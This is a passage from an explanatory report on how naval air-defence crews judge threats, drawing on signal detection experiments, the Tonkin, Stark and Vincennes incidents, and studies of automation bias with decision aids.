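The latest case counts as 1 if it was hostile and 0 if it was harmless. With α set to 0.1 for illustration, an officer who begins at 1% would reach 10.9% after one confirmed missile and pass 50% only after seven in a row, which is almost too late to matter in an attack by eight missiles. The officer may also have to judge all eight before learning the truth about any of them. But a real crew, unlike the observers in this experiment, can change its estimate at once if another ship reports incoming missiles.

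The tendency to shift estimates towards equal odds would do harm on a quiet patrol, when few tracks are hostile. An officer who mistook a 1% base rate of hostile tracks for 10% would wrongly flag 17% of harmless tracks as hostile, instead of 1.6%. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment included no category rarer than 20%.

People kept up better when the categories themselves changed slowly. In *Suboptimal Criterion Learning in Static and Dynamic Environments*, observers' criteria lagged behind the changes by only one to four trials, although the criteria also kept drifting when the categories were stable. A four-trial lag hardly matters over a long watch, but if each missile counts as one trial, it lasts for half of an eight-missile attack.

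Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study that found a similar carry-over among airport security officers. The officers searched five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many banned objects. They were better at spotting the objects in that set, and the improvement lasted through the fifth, where the objects were rare again. The carry-over helped here because the officers had been missing dangerous objects before.

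The other mistake is to apply one base rate to every track because some tracks are hostile. If ten missiles come from the west while ten airliners follow their usual route in the east, half the tracks are hostile. An officer with a d′ of 2 who uses that figure everywhere will call five or six of the airliners hostile. The same officer, using a separate figure of 1% for the airlane, will usually call none of them hostile. War may well justify raising that 1% somewhat, but not to 50%. However, keeping separate rates takes attention, and a crew under attack has little to spare.

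### Being busy

*The Effects of Secondary Task Demand on the Assessment of Threat* (Ganey, 2006) tested whether people look more dangerous to an observer who is also doing another task. Forty first-year West Point cadets saw pictures of people for one second each and rated the threat from 0 to 9. Some of the people held a rifle, a pistol or a machete, and some held nothing. In two of the three conditions, the cadets also followed a series of digits and, whenever a 2 came up, recalled the digit from two places earlier.

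The average threat rating was 4.02 without the memory task. It rose to 4.84 when the digits appeared on a screen and to 4.85 when the cadets heard them through headphones. Cadets found the spoken version harder, rating its workload at 78, compared with 66 for the visual version and 49 for judging threats alone. They also took longer to judge the pictures, but the spoken version did not raise threat ratings further. Ganey infers that having two tasks at all caused the increase, and that the cadets gave higher ratings to be safe because they could not inspect each picture properly.

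The condition without the memory task always came first, so boredom, fatigue or the effect of seeing so many weapons could explain some of the rise. Because the pictures had no right answers, we can't tell whether discrimination fell, the criterion moved or the cadets just used higher numbers. The cadets also faced no consequences for false alarms, and Ganey accepts that consequences might have changed the ratings. An officer who could shoot down an airliner has a strong reason for restraint that the cadets did not have.

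Signal detection theory also predicts that if a second task lowers d′, consistent observers should call more people threats when threats are common, but fewer when threats are rare. Ganey did not vary the share of armed people in the pictures, so the experiment did not test this prediction. The result therefore gives no reason to expect that a busy crew on quiet patrol will see threats everywhere, and the crew might just as well overlook them.

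In Ganey's second experiment, 24 male cadets judged whether people in pictures were threats while identifying sounds. They called 50.7% of the people threats when the sounds were bird calls and 64.4% when the sounds were rifle fire. Gunfire on a real street is good evidence of danger nearby, but these sounds had nothing to do with the people in the pictures, so the cadets seem to have let a general sense of danger affect their judgement of individuals. This resembles the officer who suspects the eastern airliners because of the western missiles. The parallel is loose because the cadets were training as foot soldiers, not air-defence operators, and judged people they could see.

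These experiments also lacked danger. Yates, Klatzky and Young point out in *Cognitive Performance Under Stress* that laboratory stress poses almost no threat to volunteers, as research ethics requires. Consent rules mean that the stress can seldom come as a surprise. Researchers generally hope that severe stress has the same effects as mild stress, only stronger, but Yates and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet say whether it does.

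### Threats that hardly ever come

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, reported that people often miss things that seldom appear. Dozens of experiments followed. Making a target rarer, with nothing else changed, can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30 or 40%, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. In one experiment by Wolfe's group, observers searched simulated X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives, and missed considerably more of them when the share of bags with a weapon fell from 50% to 2%. This was mainly because they needed stronger evidence before reporting a weapon. Their ability to tell bags with weapons from bags without them changed little.

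Some of this is the best response to a low base rate. In the worked example, the officer makes the best possible use of the evidence, yet the miss rate rises from 2% to 56% as the base rate falls from 50% to 1%. A higher miss rate is therefore not in itself a sign of bias, but it becomes one if the observer gives misses less weight than they deserve, which is the worry in medical screening.

Some researchers suspected a simpler cause, that people who almost always answer "absent" might press that key too quickly. Wolfe and Van Wert tested this with a simulated search in which 98% of the bags contained a target (abstract quoted in Schneier, 2010, *The Limits of Visual Inspection*). Observers raised more false alarms, but their very frequent "present" answers were no faster than usual, so hasty key presses cannot explain the whole pattern. Of these laboratory tasks, this one is also the closest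 to a saturation attack, because nearly every bag contained a target. Caruso and colleagues note that researchers have studied such high shares of targets much less often than low ones.

Even experts seem to miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe inserted the same breast X-rays into radiologists' normal clinical work and into a test set in which half the cases were cancers. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the test set, according to the article *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Caruso and colleagues cite similar results for transport security officers. It is therefore reasonable to expect trained air-defence crews to miss more threats after months without one, although their task differs from a radiologist's because they usually judge a track that the radar has already found rather than search a crowded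 image.

People may miss rare kinds of threat even when threats in general are common. In a baggage-screening game, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which each turned up less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these rare items only 27% of the times they appeared, compared with 92% for items that turned up more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A crew that has trained against one missile might similarly be slow to recognise an unfamiliar one, though a game played for fun is weak evidence for that.

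### Threats that seem to multiply as they disappear

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found the opposite effect. They showed 48 Harvard students 800 computer-generated faces, each for half a second, and asked whether each person was a threat. The faces ran in 60 steps from not very threatening to very threatening, according to earlier raters. For one group, half the faces came from the more threatening end throughout, and these students' judgements stayed the same. For the other group, that share fell from 50% in the first 200 trials to 6% from trial 351 onwards, and these students began to call faces threats that they would earlier have called harmless.

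The same thing happened when students judged whether dots were blue or purple. The shift persisted even when students were warned that blue dots would become rarer, told to stay consistent, or offered a $10 bonus for being among the five most consistent, although it was smaller among those who could win the money. When blue dots became more common instead, students became less willing to call an ambiguous dot blue.

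When targets become rare, people miss them in one set of experiments and see ones that aren't there in the other. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced much of the difference to whether people are told if their answers were right. They analysed data from 51 people who judged coloured dots with and without this feedback, while the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%. People became stricter about what counted as blue when they got feedback and laxer when they didn't, but their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed.

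Lyu and colleagues suggest that people monitor their answers using whatever information they have. Without feedback, they notice that they are answering "yes" less often, suspect that they have become too strict, and become laxer. With feedback, they notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, and become stricter. Order also mattered in a second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, where people who began with feedback did not become laxer when it stopped.

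Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, extended the finding to visual search by having people look for a letter T among Ls. With feedback, 106 people missed more Ts when 20% of displays contained one than when 80% did. Without feedback, 98 others missed no more at the lower rate but raised more false alarms. Professionals seem less prone to those extra false alarms. Lyu and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint examiners became stricter with feedback and did not shift in either direction without it, and Caruso and colleagues describe the same pattern among experts who identify blood cells. The evidence that trained crews will miss rare threats is therefore better than the evidence that they will start to see threats in ordinary traffic.

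Whether a crew tends to see too many threats or too few may depend on what it learns about its past judgements. On a routine patrol, most suspicious aircraft eventually fly past and land. Watching this happen gives the crew late and incomplete feedback, which should make it stricter about what it calls a threat. An officer whose watch ends before the doubtful tracks are resolved gets much less feedback, and is closer to the position of the Harvard students. Lyu and colleagues say that the effects of intermittent feedback are still unknown.

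The start of an attack may be the most dangerous moment for a crew without feedback. Threats suddenly become common, so the best criterion is much lower than before. But the students who saw more and more blue dots raised their criterion. If officers did the same with missiles, they would demand more evidence just when they should accept less. The result may not carry over, however, because the experiment increased the share of blue dots from 6% to 50% over some 150 trials, and a missile attack can be over before an officer has judged ten tracks.

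## How did three warship crews misread what they faced?

US Navy crews have both perceived threats that didn't exist and missed real ones. In the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964, the crews of two destroyers fought what they believed was a torpedo attack, but it almost certainly never happened. In 1987, the crew of the frigate USS Stark let an armed Iraqi aircraft approach until it fired. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner they mistook for a threat.

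These three cases show how crews judge threats under pressure, but they bear on saturation attacks only by inference, because none of the crews faced a missile saturation attack. One aircraft fired two missiles at the Stark. The Vincennes was in a gunfight with small boats when a single airliner flew towards it. The destroyer crews in the Gulf of Tonkin mistakenly believed that many torpedoes were coming.

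### Torpedoes that were not there

On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the destroyer USS Maddox. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008) treats this attack as beyond doubt. Two nights later, the Maddox was patrolling with a second destroyer, USS Turner Joy, and an intelligence warning had led the crews to expect another attack. The night was dark and the weather poor. The crews saw what looked like fast boats on radar, opened fire and turned hard to avoid torpedoes. The Maddox's sonar operator reported more than twenty torpedoes, but none hit.

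A sonar operator recognises a torpedo largely by the fast, regular beat of its propeller. A destroyer's own propellers make a similar beat at high speed. On a straight course, that sound comes from directly astern, where the operator expects it. In a hard turn, the rudder swings across the water behind the propellers and can reflect their sound, so the beat seems to come from a new direction. An operator expecting torpedoes can easily mistake it for one. The ship then turns again to dodge the supposed torpedo, and that turn produces another false report.

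Reports that arise this way are not independent evidence. Suppose an operator is three times as likely to report a torpedo when one is there as when none is. Twenty independent reports would multiply the odds of an attack by about 3.5 billion. If the ship's own turns produced all twenty, together they multiply the odds by only about three. Counting the torpedoes would also have raised doubts, because North Vietnam's torpedo boats carried two each, so more than twenty torpedoes would have required at least eleven boats.

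Within hours, Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol from the Maddox, cabled that many of the reported contacts and torpedoes looked doubtful. He suggested "freak weather effects" and "overeager sonarmen" as causes and asked for a complete evaluation before any further action. In a later message, he suspected that the sonar operator had been hearing the ship's own propellers, though he still thought the first torpedo was probably real. President Johnson still ordered air raids on North Vietnam.

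The fullest study of the intercepted messages came decades later from Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications for the US government. *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* concluded that the second attack never happened. Hanyok also concluded that the intercepts had reached officials in a form that kept the full story from them, according to NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). Witnesses disagreed about the attack. Two Navy pilots flying low near the destroyers reported gun flashes on the water, according to the naval magazine *Proceedings* (2010), although the destroyers were firing too. Another pilot, James Stockdale, insisted that "there were no boats", as quoted in NSA's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*.

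A real attack had taken place two days earlier and a new warning had just arrived, so the crews had good reason to turn to avoid a possible torpedo, even on weak evidence. The same evidence was not enough to justify an air raid.

### An hour's warning on the Stark

The Stark's crew made the opposite error with better information. Iran and Iraq were at war, and both were attacking merchant ships in the Persian Gulf. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992) counts 248 attacks on ships between March 1984 and June 1987, 153 of them by Iraq. Iraqi pilots were targeting ships that served Iran and had not yet hit a US warship.

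At 8 p.m. local time on 17 May 1987, an American radar plane warned the Stark that an Iraqi Mirage F1 fighter was approaching, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*. Soon after nine, the Mirage turned towards the ship. About two minutes later, it fired the first of two Exocet anti-ship missiles from just over 20 miles away. That missile took about two minutes to arrive. The crew was still asking the pilot by radio to identify himself. The ship's close-range Phalanx gun was on standby, and the crew armed the decoy launchers only moments before impact. A lookout saw the missile before any of the ship's sensors warned of it. The two missiles killed 37 sailors and wounded 21, according to Crane (2019), in *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark*.

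The Stark's crew had known the aircraft's type and nationality for about an hour. They had identified it correctly, which the Vincennes's crew would fail to do a year later, but they failed at threat evaluation. Iraqi fighters regularly flew down the Gulf looking for tankers, and each one that passed harmlessly was evidence that the next would too. In the laboratory, such feedback makes people require stronger evidence before they call something a threat. This could explain why the Stark's officers waited, but inattention would have looked much the same.

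The Navy's inquiry put more weight on inattention. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the U.S. Navy's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Attack on the USS Stark* (1987). He concluded that the combat system, "if properly employed", could have defended the ship before it was hit, and he accused the captain of "laxness", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. The captain and the weapons officer resigned from the Navy. The U.S. Naval Institute account treats this inquiry as more reliable than a parallel one in Congress, because the Navy cross-examined everyone involved, while the congressional committee interviewed only enlisted sailors.

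When attacks are rare, a crew can be justified in holding fire, but that hardly justifies leaving the ship's defences unready, since readying a gun and arming decoys has almost no downside. The Stark's officers seem to have put off these precautions until they had as much evidence as they would have wanted before firing.

### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The Vincennes left a much fuller record because its Aegis computers stored the radar tracks and many of the operators' button presses on tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the tapes with the crew's testimony in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

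On the morning of 3 July 1988, Iranian small boats fired on a helicopter from the cruiser Vincennes. The cruiser, which had never been in combat, and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery closed in on the boats and opened fire at 6:43 GMT. The engagement took the Vincennes into Iranian territorial waters. Four minutes after the ships opened fire, Iran Air Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and fighters, and headed for Dubai on a course towards the ships.

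The captain, Will Rogers, had reason to expect fighters. Iran had moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas on 25 June, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble around the Fourth of July. The force's standing orders required crews to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

The table sets the tapes beside what the crew believed and did. Distances are in nautical miles.

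| GMT | Aircraft's position on the tapes | In the combat information centre |
|---|---|---|
| 6:47 | 47 miles away at 900 feet | An operator labels the track "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 6:49 | About 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The crew sends its first radio warning |
| 6:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor announces an F-14; one of the ship's two guns jams |
| 6:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Rogers plans to fire at 20 miles; an officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
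| 6:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire |
| 6:53 | 15 miles, about 11,000 feet | An operator soon begins to report a descent |
| 6:54:05 | About 12 miles, 12,400 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 6:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

All 290 people on the airliner died. It had climbed steadily from take-off, inside its assigned air corridor, and had answered IFF queries with the same civilian code throughout.

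The F-14 label probably came from a different aircraft. The identification supervisor was using a separate IFF panel, which picks up replies only from the distance the operator sets. He set it on Bandar Abbas as the airliner took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so the panel could have picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. He saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s and announced an F-14. Another operator then tagged the airliner's track "F-14" on the large display.

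Rogers became aware of the track as a possible threat at about this time, when he first heard that an F-14 was approaching and not answering warnings. He decided to fire 3 minutes and 40 seconds later. He spent much of that time dealing with the boats. To bring the working gun to bear, the ship turned with full rudder at 30 knots, and books and loose equipment fell off desks in the combat information centre. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to make the decision.

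The airliner's silence was weak evidence of hostile intent. The warship's crew sent about a dozen warnings, according to the defence secretary in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, but some went out on a military frequency. Investigators thought the pilots, busy with the climb, were probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency either. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

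The crew had the altitude right for most of the flight. Their radio warnings put the aircraft at 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and then 10,000 feet, all of which match the tapes. Reports to Rogers seem to have been correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who had decided on his own to keep the commanders informed, began calling out that the aircraft was descending. Rogers decided to fire about 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these calls.

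Afterwards the crew reported that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet and descending, at 445 knots, with a military code. The tapes show it at 12,950 feet and climbing, at 385 knots, when the ship launched the first missile. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of a story unconsciously distort new information to fit it. The investigators also suggested two ordinary mistakes. The coordinator may have read out the decreasing distance instead of the altitude. The wreckage was also at about 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the missile hit, so at least one operator may have remembered that altitude and assigned it to the wrong time.

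That last explanation cannot account for calls made before the launch. However, the ship recorded other circuits but not the internal one that carried these calls, so the only evidence of their wording and timing is testimony.

The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the calls mattered. Crist thought the last call "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack and Rogers was nearly out of time. Crowe also argued that without the F-14 label the track would have stayed "assumed hostile", and the crew would have treated it the same way.

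The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, offers a partial check on that argument. Its captain saw the same aircraft climbing and judged it no threat because of its path relative to his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar emissions and past experience. Those reasons would hold even for a real F-14. Some of his crew had identified it as an airliner from its code, and people were shouting about it in the Sides's combat information centre shortly before the Vincennes fired. The comparison is limited because the Sides was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not flying straight at it.

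### What a month of challenges says about the odds

US ships in the Gulf issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft between 2 June and 2 July. Of these, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. A crew that knew only those numbers might conclude that an unidentified aircraft was about 60 times as likely to be Iranian military as civilian.

The sample supports a much narrower claim, because it includes only aircraft that a crew had judged worth challenging. The air traffic control centre in Oman handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in one week that July, or nearly 8,000 a month at that rate. Many never came near a warship, and crews presumably recognised most of the others without a challenge, so the number of airliners challenged does not indicate how many were flying.

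The figures also count military aircraft rather than attacks. According to the investigation, the last confirmed Iranian air force attack on shipping was on 2 February, five months before the shootdown. If the investigation's record is complete, none of the 125 military aircraft went on to attack a ship.

A more useful base rate for Rogers would have been the mix of aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas. The timetable for 3 July lists ten civilian flights, but some share a flight number and departure time, which leaves six separate take-offs. In the first half of June, 25 patrols of two fighters each had taken off from the airfield, or three to four aircraft a day, and an F-14 patrol had flown every day since 25 June. That makes perhaps five fighters a day to six airliners, which is close to even odds, so the crew could reasonably have taken either possibility seriously.

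When the odds are that close, one strong cue decides the matter. If a military code is twenty times as likely to come from an F-14 as from an airliner, it changes odds of 6 to 5 in favour of an airliner to about 17 to 1 in favour of a fighter. But if the code came from another aircraft, it is not evidence about this one, and the odds stay at 6 to 5. Once the Vincennes crew had attributed the code to this aircraft, they could believe it was an F-14 without any further error in reasoning, although the code never appeared again and a second query returned only the civilian one.

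Even the challenges could endanger aircraft. On 8 June the frigate USS Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as instructed and nearly collided with another airliner.

### Did the crew reject a correct machine?

Kahn and colleagues treat the Vincennes as a case of people rejecting correct information from a machine. Some of the testimony supports this reading. The officer advising Rogers on the air threat did not check the screen in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft's altitude rising. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The investigation concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the Aegis computers.

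However, Aegis never classified the aircraft as an airliner. Crowe noted that nobody had advertised the system as able to identify an aircraft's type, which was still "a matter for human judgment". The system's automatic identification rule that day applied only to tracks flying at 1,150 knots or more, which it labelled "assumed enemy". The airliner flew at about a third of that speed and set off none of the automatic alerts. The computers had its correct height, speed and code, and people supplied both of its labels.

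The crew therefore had a set of numbers, which several of them misread, misremembered or did not look at, and no verdict from the machine to reject. They also relied too much on the IFF panel. Once an operator had typed "F-14" on the large display, anyone who looked up saw a colleague's guess alongside the radar data. Algorithm aversion describes only the adviser's preference for people over his screen, and even he did not say that he thought the screen was wrong.

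Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, looks for the cause in how the Navy and its contractor RCA developed the software. The Aegis displays had no indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on ships with an earlier system, pressed for such an indicator in the 1970s but lost the argument. The large displays in front of Rogers did not show current altitude.

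Ding also cites a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, based on interviews that ended before the shootdown. The report found that Aegis crews could often guess the direction, timing and type of the threats in their tests. Such tests are poor practice for situations in which the crew's main task is to decide whether there is a threat.

Other evidence in the investigation points to the design. The IFF panel's distance setting did not follow the track the operator had selected, which is probably how the military code became attached to an airliner. The air-warfare coordinator pressed the wrong button five times while the system prompted him to select a weapon. That could equally reflect his training, since Crist described him as inexperienced.

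The most disputed design fault concerns track numbers. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, while the Sides numbered it 4131. The ships' linked computers matched the two tracks to the same aircraft and kept 4131. Within about three minutes, 4474 reappeared on the link, attached to a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone on the Vincennes who looked up 4474 would have received data on that plane, which by Ding's account was coming in to land on an aircraft carrier.

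Dotterway statistically compared the crew's recollections with the tapes and found support for this mix-up, which was also Rogers's explanation. Dotterway also concluded that stress mattered less than the Navy had thought. Consistent with the mix-up, the investigation showed that an operator on the Vincennes selected track 4474 for five seconds at 6:52, when it was flying at 448 knots. Crew members later remembered the airliner at 445 or 450 knots, although it never exceeded about 385.

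But five seconds at one console cannot easily explain what several people remembered. The investigators found that no second aircraft had carried the number 4131, which rules out one kind of mix-up but not the kind this theory proposes. Dotterway also relied partly on interviews with Rogers, who had an interest in the answer. The tapes did not preserve what Rogers and his two senior advisers did at their consoles, so it may be impossible to confirm the theory or rule it out.

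On this evidence, Ding's reading explains the false identification better than the idea that the crew rejected the machine, but it explains the altitude calls less well. A climb indicator would have helped anyone who looked at it, but the adviser did not look at the altitude he already had. Rogers had moved the adviser, his most trusted officer in air defence, to the seat beside him and had also given him a radio circuit to run. The less experienced coordinator took over the console where someone might have checked the calls.

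### The effect of the Stark

Hutchins and colleagues pair the Stark, whose captain held fire, with the Vincennes, whose captain fired. The first incident probably made the second more likely. After the Stark, US commanders received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. The U.S. Department of Defense investigation lists "the Stark incident" among the main grounds for Rogers's decision. In signal detection theory's terms, the Stark made a miss (failing to recognize a real threat) seem worse, which lowers the criterion for judging a contact hostile.

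The F-14 label further lowered the threshold for firing by making a mistake seem less harmful. Suppose a captain counts only lives, and a successful attack would kill 37 people, as on the Stark. An F-14 carries a crew of two. If the aircraft is certainly an F-14 and only its intent is in doubt, the captain should fire once the chance of an attack passes about 5%. If the aircraft is either an attacker or an airliner with 290 people aboard, the chance has to pass about 89%. Captains don't do this calculation during a gunfight, and losing a cruiser could kill far more than 37 people. Still, the label may have done as much damage by ruling out an airliner as by making an attack seem more likely.

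The memory of the Stark cannot fully explain why Rogers fired. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited until the aircraft was much closer, because he had no radar emissions to confirm that it was a fighter. Other captains in the Gulf had the same rules and also remembered the Stark. On 2 July, the day before the shootdown, the crew of USS Halsey took an aircraft to be a potentially threatening Iranian F-14 and warned it away without firing.

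## How does an automated aid change the errors?

The Vincennes crew decided for themselves what the airliner was, but software can make that judgement, as it does in Patriot's automatic identification mode. A good aid of this kind reduces the number of errors a crew makes. The remaining errors differ from those of an unaided crew in that many can come from a single fault, and they tend to fall on tracks that nobody examined.

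### Fewer errors, closer together

Suppose that 20 of 100 tracks are threats. An unaided crew identifies 80% of the threats and mistakes 20% of the harmless tracks for threats, so it misses four threats and raises 16 false alarms, for a total of 20 errors. An aid that identifies 95% of the threats and mistakes 5% of the harmless tracks for threats misses one threat and raises four false alarms. A crew that always follows the aid makes the same five errors.

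Suppose ten of the harmless tracks are friendly aircraft. A single fault, such as an expired code, removes the friendly label from all ten, and the software marks them hostile. A crew that judges each aircraft separately, and is wrong about one in five, will misjudge about two of them, while the crew that follows the software will misjudge all ten.

| | Unaided crew | Crew that always follows the aid |
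|---|---|---|
| Errors in 100 tracks, no fault | 20 | 5 |
| Errors in 100 tracks, with the fault | 20 | about 14.5 |
| Friendly aircraft misjudged out of those ten, no fault | 2 | 0.5 |
| Friendly aircraft misjudged out of those ten, with the fault | 2 | 10 |
| Chance of misjudging all ten, with the fault | 1 in 10 million | certain |

Even with the fault, the obedient crew makes fewer errors in total. Counting only errors involving the ten friendly aircraft, the obedient crew makes more on average only if the fault occurs in more than about one attack in six. A commander who only counts errors should therefore follow the aid. A commander might still refuse if losing ten aircraft at once would be far worse than losing ten on separate days, for example because they are all the fighters a carrier has in the air.

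The table probably exaggerates the advantage of separate judgement. An unaided crew that relies on the same expired code will also be wrong about all ten aircraft. Separate judgement helps only if the crew uses evidence that the fault did not affect, such as a flight path or a radio call.

A cluster of errors should be easier to notice than scattered ones. If the aid's 5% errors were independent, it would mislabel all ten aircraft about once in ten trillion attempts, so ten hostile labels appearing together almost certainly have a common cause, but that cause could be a real attack. If the aircraft were already displayed as friendly and all switched to hostile together, the crew has good reason to suspect the software. If they first appear on radar without a friendly label, they look much like the raid the crew is expecting.

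Kahn and colleagues describe a civilian case in which one fault produced hundreds of errors. A faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who run local branches, for embezzlement. The number of suspects was a reason to doubt the system, much as the number of reported torpedoes was in the Gulf of Tonkin. But officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing than that the system was wrong.

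### Not looking

An aid causes errors most directly when its output replaces the search for evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published a well-known experiment on this in 1999, and *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes it in detail.

Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and watched gauges for readings in a red zone. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

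Students with the aid made more omission errors, missing an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also made commission errors, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

Yet the aided students did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and lost about 6 on the other 12. The loss may be somewhat overstated, because the unaided group's near-perfect record on the unannounced events partly reflects lenient scoring. Skitka counted any button press as noticing those events, but required the right button for ordinary ones.

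This experiment is better evidence of bias than most combat cases because the gauges were infallible and on the same screen. A student who followed a wrong instruction had no good reason to prefer it to the gauge. Officers seldom have such reliable evidence about an aircraft, so we can rarely be as sure that an officer was wrong to follow an aid.

The students underrated the aid, estimating its accuracy at about 82% when it was 94%, but they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.66 for commission errors. However, they reported this feeling after the flights and may have been explaining their own behaviour in hindsight.

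The students with the aid tracked the target no better than those without it and found the experiment just as difficult. They may have left the gauges unread to save attention for the joystick, but any effort this saved did not visibly help them elsewhere.

*Automation* does not establish whether these students failed to look at the gauges or looked and still deferred to the aid. The ethics article *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* treats these as different failings. In weak automation bias, a person relies on an aid's cue, or on the absence of one, without checking easily available contrary evidence. In strong automation bias, the person knows about the contrary evidence and follows the aid anyway. The article likens the weak form to complacency and considers it plausibly negligent. But an officer who has eight seconds for a track may have had no chance to look, in which case even a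 charge of negligence seems unfair.

Adding a second person does not necessarily help, since two people who both rely on the same aid for alerts are not independent checks. In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found no reliable difference in either kind of error between people working alone and in pairs. The second student also had arithmetic problems to solve, much as a second officer would have other duties.

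### What an alert or a silence is worth

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, use two terms that the psychologist Joachim Meyer had developed for the ways people depend on a warning system. Compliance means acting as if there is a problem when the system gives an alert. Reliance means acting as if there is none when it stays silent. How much of each is reasonable depends on the base rate as well as the quality of the system. Here is the same aid, which catches 95% of threats and accuses 5% of harmless tracks, in three settings:

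| Tracks that are threats | Alerts that are correct | Silent tracks that are really threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (quiet patrol) | 16% | 1 in about 1,900 |
| 20% (the example above) | 83% | 1 in 77 |
| 50% (under attack) | 95% | 1 in 20 |

On patrol, five in six of the aid's alerts are false, and a track it does not flag is almost always safe. A crew that spends months in those conditions learns to doubt alerts and to assume that unflagged tracks are safe. When an attack begins, the aid itself has not changed, but nearly every alert is correct and an unflagged track is almost a hundred times as likely to be a threat as it was on patrol, so both habits become dangerous.

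Even a crew that checks the tracks on which the aid is silent should miss more of the threats among them than it would unaided, because this aid's silence cuts the odds of a threat by a factor of 19. If the crew in the example takes that into account and gives equal weight to its two error rates, it will mistake only 0.5% of the harmless tracks on which the aid is silent for threats, down from 20% unaided. But it will also catch only 18% of the threats that the aid has overlooked, down from 80% unaided. An investigator who finds one of these missed threats will think the officer trusted the aid over visible evidence, although the officer was using both as well as possible.

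Alberdi (2009), a review that draws partly on a case study in health care, objects to the word "over-reliance" for a related reason. Several different mechanisms can lead people who use alerting systems to miss things. Calling them all over-reliance suggests that users need more training or stricter procedures, which address only some of the causes. This argument does not excuse most of the events that students missed in Skitka's experiment. The gauges were always right, so a student who checked them would have known what to do even when the aid was silent.

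### Too many alarms

An aid has a criterion too, which its designer can set to favour either misses or false alarms. Dixon and colleagues tested which kind of error harms the user's performance more. Thirty-two students tracked a target with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. In half of the 80 scored trials, the gauge left its safe range and the student had to report it.

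One group of students had no aid and another had a perfect one. Two more groups had aids that were right in 60% of trials. One signaled all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, while the other gave no false alarms but signaled only eight failures. The students knew beforehand which kind of error to expect.

| Aid | Discrimination (d′) | Average time to report a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
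| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to misses | 2.61 | 0.88 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 s |

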